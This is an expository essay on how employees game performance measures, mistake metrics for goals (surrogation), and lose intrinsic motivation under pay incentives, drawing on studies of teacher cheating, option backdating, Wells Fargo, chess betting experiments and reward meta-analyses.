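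Either sign could appear by chance, so they estimated how many more classrooms showed both than chance would produce. Suppose that 5 per cent of honest classrooms show the jump in scores, 5 per cent show strange answers, and the two are unrelated. If all 4,000 classrooms were honest, about ten would show both. If 110 do, teachers or administrators probably cheated in about 100 of them.

Jacob and Levitt found evidence of cheating in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4 to 5 per cent, which they consider a minimum. They tested their method by altering some answer sheets themselves, and it missed many cases of moderate cheating, especially when they avoided changing long blocks of answers. It was also unlikely to catch a teacher who gave pupils extra time.

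The district then let Jacob and Levitt test the method on new results. In the spring of 2002 it retested about 120 classrooms, using a different version of the test and its own trained staff. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that scores fell sharply in the classrooms they had suspected. Classrooms with equally large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept almost all of their gains, and so did classrooms chosen at random. The method could therefore distinguish cheating from good teaching, at least where the cheating was crude enough to leave a pattern. The Chicago Maroon later reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

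Cheating increased when the stakes rose. From 1996, the district put schools with low reading scores on probation and required pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many low achievers, but not in those with average or better pupils. The teachers weren't necessarily driven purely by pay. A teacher who changed a child's answers might have wanted to protect her school or spare the child another year in the same grade, and we can't tell her motive from the answer sheets.

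Executives falsified the grant dates of their stock options. A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it, so an executive profits only if the share price rises after the grant. Suppose the price was $40 on 3 May and $50 on 31 May. If a company decides on 31 May to grant 100,000 options but dates them 3 May, it gives the executive an immediate gain of $1 million. The executive then gains from a rise that happened before the grant, although the option was meant to reward a future rise.

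*On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 awards to chief executives from 1992 to 2002 and compared each share's return with the return predicted from movements in the wider market. For awards that did not follow a regular yearly schedule, shares did about 3 per cent worse than predicted in the thirty trading days before the award and nearly 4 per cent better in the thirty days after it. The pattern was much weaker for scheduled awards.

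Executives might have produced this pattern with honestly dated awards, by arranging them just before they expected good news about the company. But Lie found that the part of the return driven by the wider market was also unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. Executives often know what is about to happen to their own company, but they are much less likely to foresee how the whole market will move over the next few weeks. Lie therefore concluded that companies had probably chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight.

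A change in the law on 29 August 2002 provided a better test. Executives now had to report an award to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, within two business days. Before that, they could often wait until after the end of the financial year. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) found that the unusual returns in the weeks just before and after an award were five or six times as large before the rule as after it. Under the new rule, there were no unusual returns when companies reported an award within a day, but the pattern remained when they reported late and tended to be stronger the longer they waited.

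To estimate how common the practice was, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, used a simple calculation. If nobody manipulates the dates, shares should do better after the grant than before it about half the time. If a fraction p of grants is manipulated and always shows a better return afterwards, only the honest grants can show a worse one, and half of them will. So if q is the share of grants with a worse return afterwards,

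p = 1 − 2q

Among 39,888 grants to top executives from 1996 to 2005, q was about 43 per cent, which gives an estimate that 13.6 per cent were backdated or otherwise manipulated. For unscheduled grants at the market price, where backdating was most useful, the estimate fell from 23 per cent before the rule to 10 per cent after it. For grants reported late, it was still about 20 per cent.

Demanding targets for selling accounts and other products led branch staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, to falsify records on a much larger scale. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined the bank $100 million because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank's analysis had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorized. Some employees briefly moved customers'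 money into the new accounts to make them look genuine.

In a 2020 settlement with the Department of Justice, Wells Fargo admitted that it had pressed staff to meet unrealistic targets between 2002 and 2016. Employees called many of the resulting practices "gaming". The pressure came partly from bonuses and partly from staff's fear of losing their jobs if they missed their targets.

### What gives gaming away

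Thresholds make gaming easier to detect because results tend to bunch on the side that pays. Suppose 200 salespeople finish the year within 5 per cent of their quota. If the quota didn't matter, we would expect roughly 100 to finish just below it and 100 just above. If 40 finish below and 160 above, about 60 of them have probably done something to reach the quota. Deadlines have a similar effect on timing, with a rush of sales in the last week and a lull the week after.

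Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone has gamed the measure, since people also work harder when they are close to a bonus. Researchers need further evidence, such as a fall in sales after the deadline, or scores that drop sharply when someone else gives the test. They also need to know what would have happened without the incentive. One Fortune 500 maker of office equipment also sold through independent dealers, who had no reason to concentrate their sales at the end of a quarter. The dealers' sales rose then anyway and fell the following month, probably because customers were spending what remained in their budgets. A researcher who saw only the company's total sales could easily have blamed its salespeople for this pattern.

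Totals can also hide gaming. In the quota example, a salesperson with nine sales pulls one into March and a colleague with eleven pushes one into April, so the company's monthly totals stay the same. To detect this, a researcher needs each person's results and their distance from the quota. Even good evidence of gaming across a group may not identify who did it. Lie warned that his method might be useless for identifying particular companies that had backdated options.

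Gaming leaves the fewest traces when pay rises smoothly and the agent spreads the gaming evenly over time. A salesperson on a flat commission who always talks customers into products they don't need produces no rush of sales before a deadline or lull after it. A training agency that has always turned away difficult cases has no earlier record to compare with its current one. The best-documented cases therefore come from schemes with sharp thresholds and from people who took few precautions, so we can't use them to estimate how much gaming there is in other jobs.

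### Does the extra work outweigh the gaming?

Employers who know that people game bonuses may still be right to use them, because the extra output can be worth more than the gaming costs. To find out, we need to measure both the extra work and the work that was only moved from one period to another, at the same company. We can do this with the office-equipment company's records, which show monthly revenue and quotas for each of 2,570 salespeople from 1999 to 2001. About half of their pay came from incentives, including a bonus each quarter and a larger one at the end of the year.

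When salespeople move a sale forward, their revenue rises before the deadline and falls by a similar amount afterwards, whereas working harder raises it without a matching fall. In the last month of the year, revenue per salesperson averaged about $62,000 more than expected from the dealers' sales and each person's usual level. In the following month it was about $6,300 lower than expected, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that about a tenth of the year-end increase was business moved from January and the rest was additional.

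The result depended heavily on the method of analysis. A simpler calculation, which used averages for each sales force and ignored the quarterly bonuses, showed a fall in January almost twice as large as the rise in December. That would have suggested that the annual bonus did little except move sales from January to December. But the quarterly bonuses had raised sales in other months too, which made the December rise look smaller and the January fall look larger than they were.

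The bonuses did not motivate salespeople who were very far from their quota, and who may have given up. The company's managers met their staff regularly to discuss each prospective sale, which would have made delays harder to hide. Customers seem to have bought according to their own budgets, so a salesperson who tried to change the date might have lost the sale.

These results are consistent with Larkin's, since software salespeople could use discounts to influence when customers signed. They show that a quota need not produce much gaming where the agent has little control over timing. But the revenue figures leave out some possible costs. A discount that brings in a new customer adds revenue even if the company makes no profit on the sale. The records also don't show how the same people would have performed on a flat commission, which might have motivated them just as well without a quota.

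Even the timing of a bonus may affect how much people game their targets. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships that tested paying bonuses in advance and reclaiming them if targets were missed, without changing the amount. Paying in advance reduced sales by about 5 per cent, or $45 million in revenue over four months. Some behavioural economists expect such schemes to make people work harder, because people dislike losing what they already have, but Pierce attributes the lost sales at least partly to a stronger incentive to game the targets.

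## When do employees mistake the metric for the goal?

A salesperson who moves a sale from April to March knows that her company gains nothing by it, but the metric-internalizing worker at the call centre believes that a short call is a good one. Accounting researchers call this mistake surrogation. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term for managers who act as though a measure were the thing it represents. The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri had earlier used the word "surrogate" for anything that conveys information about something else, and he held that figures are useful only for conveying such information.

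Suppose a company judges its IT help desk technicians by how many tickets they close per shift, an example from Strategic Finance's *let me explain!*. One technician takes the easy tickets and leaves the difficult ones in the queue for weeks because he wants a good evaluation. A colleague does the same because she has come to believe that closing as many tickets as possible is best for users.

People who write about surrogation don't always distinguish it from gaming. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* presents Wells Fargo as a famous case of surrogation, but employees who opened accounts without customers' permission knew what they were doing. If anyone at the bank surrogated, it was more likely the managers who took the number of accounts per customer as proof of a good relationship. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational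 Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) gives the example of lecturers who raise grades near the end of a semester to get better student evaluations. Those lecturers are gaming the measure, because they act on their knowledge of how the university will judge them.

### What people do when the measure stops paying

An employer can tell whether employees have mistaken the metric for the goal by no longer rewarding the metric, putting them in a situation where the metric and the goal call for different actions, and seeing which one they follow.

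Suppose that at the call centre a ten-minute call solves the caller's problem and a four-minute call doesn't. The company used to pay a bonus for short calls. It now ignores call length and pays $1 for each problem that an auditor confirms as solved. A worker who spends ten minutes on each call solves six problems an hour and earns $6 in bonuses. If she keeps every call to four minutes, she takes fifteen calls an hour and earns no bonus.

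| | Bonus for short calls | No bonus | $1 per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-driven worker | Short calls | No preference | Long calls |
| Mission-driven worker | Long calls | Long calls | Long calls |
| Metric-internalizing worker | Short calls | Short calls | Short calls, at a cost of $6 an hour |

Simply dropping the bonus is a weak test, because the pay-driven worker then has no reason to prefer either kind of call and may keep to her old routine out of habit. If she is paid for solved problems instead, she earns less by keeping that routine. Choi and colleagues found surrogation in both situations. Participants kept favouring the measure after the incentive for it had ended, and also when doing so meant giving up pay.

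Even a worker who sincerely believes in short calls might change her mind after a few poor payslips if her pay depends on the real goal. So we should expect surrogation to last longest where nobody checks the real goal, which is also where an employer is most likely to rely on a substitute measure.

### Chess players and the material count

Jeremiah Bentley ran a version of this test with chess in an experiment published in 2019 and described by Strategic Finance. The material count is a crude measure of who is winning, based only on which pieces are left on the board. The engine score is better because it also accounts for where the pieces stand.

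Experienced chess players acted as employees. In each of three phases, they studied ten boards, saw the material count for each, and bet on whether white or black would win. They bet for themselves in the first and third phases. In the second, they bet on behalf of a boss, who compared four employees at a time and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw the material counts and the bets, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results. An employee could therefore impress the boss by betting heavily on whichever side the material count favoured.

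In some games one side was ahead because it had more material, and in others because its pieces were better placed. One game of the first kind had an engine score of 4.34 and a material count of 4. Another, of the second kind, had an engine score of 4.36 and a material count of 0. An experienced player should bet about the same on both, so Bentley measured bias as

bias = average bet on material advantages − average bet on positional advantages

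Suppose, for example, that a player first bets $6 on each kind of game, so her bias is zero. When she plays for the boss, she bets $8 on material advantages and $4 on positional ones, so her bias rises to $4. If she was only trying to please the boss, her bias should return to zero in the last phase. If it stays at $4, she has come to trust the material count more than at the start and is now losing her own money because of it.

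Bentley also divided the players into two groups. All of them wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only one group knew that the boss would read the explanations. In the group whose explanations went unread, bias rose when the players bet for the boss and did not return to its original level afterwards. In the other group, bias barely changed in any phase. Since both groups wrote explanations, the effort of writing can't account for the difference.

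The result is more striking because the players were experienced, and serious chess players know that position matters. But the last phase had only ten boards, so we can't tell whether the bias would have lasted a week. Some of it may also have been momentum, since the players had just spent ten boards betting on material. Strategic Finance concludes that such a bias is very hard to remove once incentives are in place, but this experiment can't establish that.

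### Surrogation with and without pay

In two experiments in the 2012 paper that introduced the term "surrogation", Choi and colleagues compared people paid on a single measure of a strategic goal with people paid on several measures of it. A company that wants satisfied customers, for example, might pay its managers on a survey score alone, or on the score together with complaints and repeat purchases. Surrogation was more common when pay depended on one measure.

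To compare performance pay with fixed pay, Akinyele asked 80 online workers to imagine managing a city's water-treatment plant and choosing one of nine ways to cut treatment costs. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range but could lower its quality. Half the participants received a fixed $5, and the other half received 20 per cent of the savings in an experimental currency. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers counted as more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay. Akinyele also described the city council as rigid to some participants and flexible to others, but this made no detectable difference.

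The large gap between 4.56 and 6.98 could be due to pay alone, without anyone mistaking savings for good management. Participants on performance pay earned more by choosing the options that saved more, so a purely pay-driven person who fully understood the risk to the water would have chosen them too. A second round with everyone on fixed pay would have helped distinguish the two explanations. Money would explain the first result if the average in the performance-pay group had then dropped to about 4.5, while surrogation would be the better explanation if it had stayed near 7.

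Surrogation can also occur without any pay for the measure. *Surrogation fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2022) found that managers surrogated when they merely had a measure in front of them, even when they knew it counted no more towards their pay than other measures did.

The multitask model can't explain this result, because in that model a measure that isn't tied to pay has no effect. If Black and colleagues are right, managers may still follow a figure after the company abolishes the bonus for it but leaves it on everyone's screen.

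### Why the measure takes the goal's place

The usual explanation is attribute substitution, which Choi and colleagues took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. When people face a difficult question, they often answer a related, easier one without noticing. A manager who wants to know whether customers are delighted may instead ask whether the survey score went up, which is easier to answer because the manager already has the score. This substitution happens only when the goal is hard to grasp, the measure comes readily to mind, and the person fails to reject the substitute.

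An earlier version of the 2022 paper, *Surrogation*, offers some support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than not surrogating. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, looked for signs of this by scanning people's brains as they read phrases describing either measures or strategies. Some brain regions respond more to concrete words, such as "hammer", than to abstract ones, such as "justice". These regions were also more active when people read about measures than about strategies. More brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation.

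This fits the theory, but the second finding is only a correlation. Thinking harder may protect people from surrogation, as the researchers believe, or people who already distinguish the measure from the goal may take longer to answer because they have two things to weigh. An experiment that randomly gave some people plenty of time and hurried the rest would help settle the question.

Bentley proposed a different cause, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. A chess player who bets on material to please a boss can ease that discomfort by deciding that material is what matters. As this explanation predicts, he found a larger effect among people with a strong preference for consistency. But discomfort can't be the whole explanation, because the managers in the 2022 paper surrogated without any reward that could have tempted them to act against their beliefs. Attribute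 substitution explains that case more easily. It might also explain the chess experiment, if players thought less about the material count when they knew the boss would also have their explanations to consider.

### A new goal, a new belief or a shortcut

Suppose the help desk stops counting tickets and a technician still takes only the easy ones. She might now want a high count for its own sake. She might want to help users as much as ever, but believe that a high count is how to do it. Or she might recognize, if asked, that a high count isn't the same as helping users, but find it tiring to work out which ticket matters most.

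The test described above can distinguish this technician from a gamer, but it can't show which of these changes has happened to her. To find out, the company could show her that people with difficult tickets were losing days of work, which should correct a mistaken belief but would not change a new goal. If she is using a shortcut, she should stop when the company gives her more time to choose each ticket or sorts them by urgency for her.

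The experiments so far point to mistaken beliefs and shortcuts, and none shows that anyone came to want the measure for itself. In the last phase of the chess experiment, the players profited only by predicting the winner, and betting on the side with more material did not get them any more material. Their bias is therefore hard to explain as a new desire for material. They seem instead to have predicted poorly, either because they had come to overrate the material count or because it was quicker to use. The response times in the brain-imaging study also suggest a shortcut.

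This should encourage employers, since correcting a belief or removing the need for a shortcut is presumably easier than changing what someone wants. But these were short laboratory experiments, which can't reproduce the attachment someone may feel to a number after building a career on it.

### Surrogation at work

Laboratory tasks could exaggerate or understate surrogation. Akinyele's participants had never met the people who would drink the water and may have found it easy to forget them. The manager of a real plant would have those people in mind, but would also have spent years reading monthly cost reports.

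There is little evidence from real workplaces, partly because gaming is hard to rule out. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company, given the pseudonym Beta Corp., that scored its workers with a system called TechMetric. Salaries and annual bonuses depended on sales, not on the score. But workers with low scores risked missing promotion and had to take remedial training, and many of them covertly gamed the system. Someone who looked only at the pay records would have missed these incentives and might have taken the workers' interest in the score for surrogation (mistaking the metric for the goal). Managers praised rising scores and sent low scorers for advice to colleagues who gamed the system heavily. The managers may have mistaken better scores for better work, in which case their own surrogation rewarded the gaming, or they may have known about the gaming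 and not minded.

In *Qualitative study of views and experiences of performance management for healthcare-associated infections*, hospital staff told interviewers that targets for particular infections, such as the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA, had led hospitals to neglect others. A consultant thought that wound infections deserved more attention than some of the infections with targets. Another participant worried that "we forget about why we're doing certain things", which sounds a lot like surrogation. But someone who says this has noticed, at least during the interview, that the metric differs from the goal, so interviews are likely to miss people who have completely forgotten the difference.

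Some executives want their staff to surrogate, that is, to treat the measures as the strategy. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 managers and found that senior executives deliberately designed dashboards of key figures to make the managers below them do this. This can be sensible if the measures are good, since nobody has to work out the strategy afresh for each decision. The managers who used these dashboards thought the dashboards improved performance, but their opinion is weak evidence, because a manager who has surrogated will tend to think performance is good whenever the dashboard looks good.

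### What reduces surrogation?

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that taking part in the choice appears necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. It isn't always necessary, since Bentley later reduced surrogation just by letting a boss read employees' explanations. A company also can't let most of its staff choose its strategy.

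Explanations are more practical, although they take time to write and read. They worked in the chess experiment even though the boss could not check them against the boards. At a help desk, a technician could write that she closed only two tickets because one of them needed her particular skills.

Another approach is to let managers change their own measures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023) reports an experiment on product innovation decisions that varied whether managers could do this and how fast the business environment was changing. Flexible measures significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. UNSW BusinessThink gives the example of a carmaker that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, a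 manager with flexible measures can add one for that. The researchers think this works because having to ask whether a measure is still suitable reminds managers that it isn't the strategy.

In an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Michael Harris and William Tayler recommend that companies involve staff in forming the strategy and loosen the link between metrics and pay. They also advise using several metrics, according to a summary by NC State's ERM Initiative, which notes that Wells Fargo now tracks a range of customer measures. The 2012 experiments support using several metrics, but *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns against adding them freely. In its model, each new indicator becomes another objective competing for people's attention, so a company that measures more may perform worse.

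These two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of measures. Choi and colleagues' participants had several measures of the same goal, which makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the goal. When a company keeps adding measures of different goals, its managers have more chances to mistake a measure for a goal.

How a company talks about its metrics may also matter. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, published in August 2026, describes research which found that the values and stories surrounding a metric can strongly influence managers' choices. That influence need not reduce surrogation, because a story can also draw attention to the wrong number.

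Some of these remedies could make gaming easier. A manager who can rewrite his own measures can choose ones he already does well on, and a lazy technician can use a written explanation to make excuses. An employer who suspects gaming may therefore prefer to let her managers propose new measures but make the final decision herself.

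## Does paying people weaken the motives they already had?

Crowding out happens when a bonus, a fine or some other control makes a mission-driven worker care less about his work. For example, a volunteer who reads to hospital patients might enjoy the visits less once the hospital starts paying her $5 for each one, and she might stop coming if the payments end. This is different from a bonus leading a worker to neglect part of his job even though he cares about it as much as before.

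In Besley and Ghatak's equation for effort, e = b + m, b is the bonus and m is the value that the agent places on success for its own sake. The equation does not allow for crowding out, because m does not depend on b. Suppose instead that m is 0.3 without a bonus and drops to 0.1 with any bonus. A bonus of 0.1 then lowers effort from 0.3 to 0.2, so a small bonus can be worse than none. A bonus of 0.2 leaves effort unchanged, and a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 0.6, less than the 0.8 it would have reached if m had not fallen.

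An employer can see how hard people work, but not m. The table shows what she might see if she introduces a bonus of 0.2 and later ends it.

| | Effort before the bonus | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus adds to the worker's own motive | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The motive weakens while the bonus lasts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The motive weakens for good | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The worker ignores the bonus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

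Psychologists usually test for crowding out by introducing a payment, withdrawing it and watching what people do next. If effort ends up lower than it started, the worker's own motive has probably weakened. If effort never changes, the bonus may have weakened the motive for a while, or the worker may have ignored it, so a weak effect of pay doesn't prove crowding out. A larger bonus could help separate these two explanations. A bonus of 0.5 would raise the worker's effort to 0.6 if her motive had weakened, but her effort would stay at 0.3 if she ignores bonuses.

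### The early studies

The social scientist Richard Titmuss started the debate in 1970 with *The Gift Relationship*, a book that compared the United States, which then paid blood donors, with Britain, which did not. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, he thought payment would attract poorer people who needed the money and were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, and would put off people who gave blood out of altruism. Only the second effect is crowding out, since the first concerns who donates.

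Economists were sceptical. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports that Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow both assumed in their replies that payment simply adds to altruism, as it does when m is fixed.

Psychologists too had reason to doubt that rewards could do harm, because in 1971 most of them were behaviourists, who held that people do more of whatever brings a reward and less of whatever brings a punishment (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, *Beyond Reinforcement*, 2019). That year Edward Deci published *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, best known for an experiment in which two groups of university students worked on Soma puzzles, whose pieces fit together into different shapes. The experiment had three one-hour sessions on consecutive days, according to the consultancy Zviran. Deci paid one group in the middle session only, and measured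 the students' interest by how long they kept playing with the puzzle when they were free to do something else. Interest tended to fall among the students he had paid. In a separate experiment he praised other students instead of paying them, and their interest tended to rise.

The evidence was thin. Another of Deci's experiments, on students who wrote headlines for a college newspaper, had only eight participants, and he measured how fast they wrote but not how well. Calder's 1975 paper *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* listed methodological problems with Deci's work.

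Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss residents who might have a nuclear waste site built nearby. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in a survey of 305 residents, 50.8 per cent were willing to accept the site when the question didn't mention money, but only 24.6 per cent when it included compensation. In another survey of 206 residents, the share fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The amount offered made no difference. The usual interpretation is that many residents saw accepting the site as a civic duty until someone offered to pay them for it.

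Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published two studies in 2000. In one, daycare centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. According to Huffman and Bognanno's *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives* (2018), lateness got worse and did not improve when the centres dropped the fine. In the other study, people in a laboratory did worse on low performance pay than on none, and better on higher pay. Among people collecting donations for charity, those on a low commission also did worse than unpaid volunteers. Those on a higher commission did better than those on the low one, but no better than the volunteers. We would expect both results if any payment reduces m by a fixed amount, since only a large enough bonus can make up for the loss.

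### How a payment might weaken a motive

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that agents learn something from the incentive itself. A manager usually knows more than a new employee about how pleasant a task is, and perhaps about how likely the employee is to do it well. If she offers a bonus, the employee may infer that the task is dull or that she doesn't trust him to do it unprompted.

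Suppose a museum attendant thinks a night shift is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant. She knows that managers offer a bonus for 80 per cent of unpleasant shifts and 20 per cent of pleasant ones. If her manager offers her a bonus, she should conclude that there is an 80 per cent chance the shift is unpleasant. If he doesn't, she should conclude that there is an 80 per cent chance it is pleasant. Apart from the pay, a pleasant shift is worth $50 to her and an unpleasant one is worth nothing, so she expects $40 of enjoyment from a shift without a bonus and $10 from a shift with one. A $10 bonus therefore makes the shift less attractive than no bonus would, because enjoyment and bonus together come to $20. A $40 bonus brings the total to $50 and makes the shift more attractive.

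On this account, an attendant who has worked nights for years should barely react to the offer, because she already knows what night work is like. The bonus could also raise m, because, as Huffman and Bognanno point out, a worker may take a generous incentive as a sign that the task is important.

In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, paying for a good deed can discourage it by making it weaker evidence of generosity. Someone who gives blood for nothing shows others, and perhaps herself, that she is generous. Suppose that twenty people in an office give blood without payment, and that offering $50 would bring in twenty more who only want the money. A colleague who sees someone at the blood drive would then have to assume an even chance that she came for the money. If being thought generous is worth $120 to her, the payment gives her $50 but reduces the value of her reputation by $60, so she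 may stay at home. Refusing the money would protect her reputation only if people knew she had refused it.

The donor still wants to help patients as much as she did before. The payment has only spoiled the reward of looking generous, so it should do less harm when nobody is watching, unless she worries about what it implies about her in her own eyes. Once the payments end, donating should be as good a sign of generosity as it was before.

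The daycare study suggests another explanation, that people start to see an act as a purchase instead of a duty. When there is no fine, a parent who is late is imposing on a teacher who wants to go home, and most parents feel bad about that. If the centre charges $3, the parent may see it as a low price for an extra half hour of childcare. Removing the fine may not bring back the guilt, because the parent may still see late collection as a service, which is now free.

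Many psychologists instead emphasize autonomy. In this view, which Calder traces to Richard deCharms, people who receive a reward come to feel that it controls their behaviour, and so lose interest in the activity. This could explain why praise and money had opposite effects in Deci's two puzzle experiments, if students felt that praise recognized their skill and that money controlled them.

Most of these accounts can explain most of the early findings, so those findings can't be used to decide which is right. The accounts differ more in their predictions about whether and when motivation recovers after the payments stop. A donor worried about her reputation should recover as soon as the payments stop. An attendant who wrongly inferred that night shifts are unpleasant should recover after working a few of them. Someone who has come to see a duty as a purchase may not recover at all.

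### What happens when the pay stops?

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies like Deci's and measured interest by what people did when they were free to choose. Rewards for taking part in a task lowered interest by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If interest follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 means about 66 per cent of unrewarded people are more interested than the average rewarded person.

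Other reviewers have disagreed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that the effect was minimal and largely irrelevant to schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that this analysis was seriously flawed. Management researchers were still debating the effect in 2015, when Shaw and Gupta, in *Let the evidence speak again!*, called the idea that financial incentives erode intrinsic motivation a myth.

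Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers chose to measure. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found that none reported all three of the time people spent on a task, how much they produced and how fast they worked. These measures can conflict. If people who used to be paid solve ten puzzles in fifteen minutes while the others take twenty, the payment seems to have reduced their interest as measured by time, made no difference as measured by output, and helped as measured by speed. The tests were also small, with a typical sample of 15 people, according to Madrian's interview with Esteves-Sorenson, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*.

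Esteves-Sorenson and Broce then ran their own test, in which people tasted and rated cookies. The participants had volunteered in return for nothing but more cookies, so they presumably enjoyed the task, and they didn't know they were in a study. Some learned at the start of the first session that they would get 75 cents for each cookie they rated, and at the start of the second that the pay had ended. A control group got no money in either session.

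While the pay lasted, the paid group rated 62 per cent more cookies than the control group and worked 29 per cent faster. After it ended, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster. Their ratings seemed to become sloppier, but the researchers suspect they were annoyed at losing the money. People who feel cheated may do a worse job even if they like the work as much as ever, so annoyance could also explain some of the harm that earlier researchers found after withdrawing pay. Another group knew from the start that only the first session was paid, and the pay didn't harm their performance either.

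Huffman and Bognanno used a similar design with paid workers and got the opposite result. A marketing agency hired 39 people at $18 an hour to persuade visitors at a street festival to sign up for a mobile payment service by text. For one hour, 20 of them earned an extra $5 for each sign-up. They signed up more people during that hour than the control group, who got no bonus, but their results then declined until they were doing worse than the control group.

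The researchers had announced that the bonus would last only an hour, so its end should not have surprised anyone. They surveyed the workers afterwards and found little sign of tiredness, which would have been a more obvious explanation after an hour of harder work. Many workers said they had become less motivated, though a minority said they had become more motivated.

This is some of the better evidence for crowding out in a real job, but it comes from 39 people on one afternoon. The two groups also worked on different blocks of the street, so the comparison would mislead if the crowds on those blocks changed differently during the day. The agency could not see how many people each worker had signed up, which made the workers' own motives unusually important. A similar loss of motivation might do less damage in a closely supervised job.

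### Does pay improve performance at all?

An employer may accept her staff enjoying their work a little less if they do it better. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, combined 183 samples, totalling 212,468 people, from schools, workplaces and physical activities. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they also had incentives, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.45. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of performance better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

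This fits the multitask model, in which paying for quantity increases quantity, while unmeasured quality depends on how much the worker cares. But people may also enjoy a task because they are good at it, so the correlations don't measure how much enjoying the task more would improve someone's performance.

Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when incentives depended directly on performance, which they compared to crowding out. But the incentives may not have reduced intrinsic motivation. If a commission makes the salespeople who need money work much harder, need will account for more of the differences in sales and enjoyment will account for less, even if everyone enjoys selling as much as before.

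*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) examines the simpler question of whether pay raises performance, using 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. The average correlation between incentives and performance, after allowing for other factors, was 0.046, and even that was probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish statistically significant results. A positive effect usually counts as significant if its test statistic is above 1.96. Of the estimates within 0.05 of that threshold, 29 were above it and only 4 were below.

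When Cala and colleagues corrected for this, most of their methods gave an average of about 0.02. After allowing for differences between the studies, they estimated 0.07 for laboratory experiments and −0.01 for field experiments, which they could not distinguish from zero. Larger rewards worked no better on average than smaller ones, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini found in the laboratory that low pay does harm and high pay helps.

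Cala and colleagues found that pay worked about equally badly for dull tasks and interesting ones. If it worked badly because it crowds out other motives, it should work better for dull tasks, where there is little enjoyment to lose. The result is therefore evidence against this explanation, but they note that it doesn't rule out crowding out entirely, because some people enjoy tasks that others find dull.

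They also suggest that people may have been thinking about the reward instead of the task, or that the experiments measured performance too poorly to detect an improvement. People may also have already been trying as hard as they could. Dessi and Rustichini (2015), in *Strong intrinsic motivation*, gave people challenging tasks that told them something about their own ability. Money had no significant effect on their performance, apparently because they were so keen to do well that money could neither increase nor reduce their motivation.

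A bonus can be useful to an employer even when its correlation with output is close to zero. Suppose a firm gives half its workers a bonus, which raises their average output from 100 units to 105. If workers' output varies widely, with a standard deviation of 50 units, the correlation between having the bonus and producing more is only about 0.05. If the standard deviation is 10, the correlation is about 0.24. In both cases, the firm gains five units from each worker who gets the bonus. Cala and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows statistical rather than economic importance, but they use guidelines from other economic research to argue that correlations below 0.07 usually go with negligible effects.

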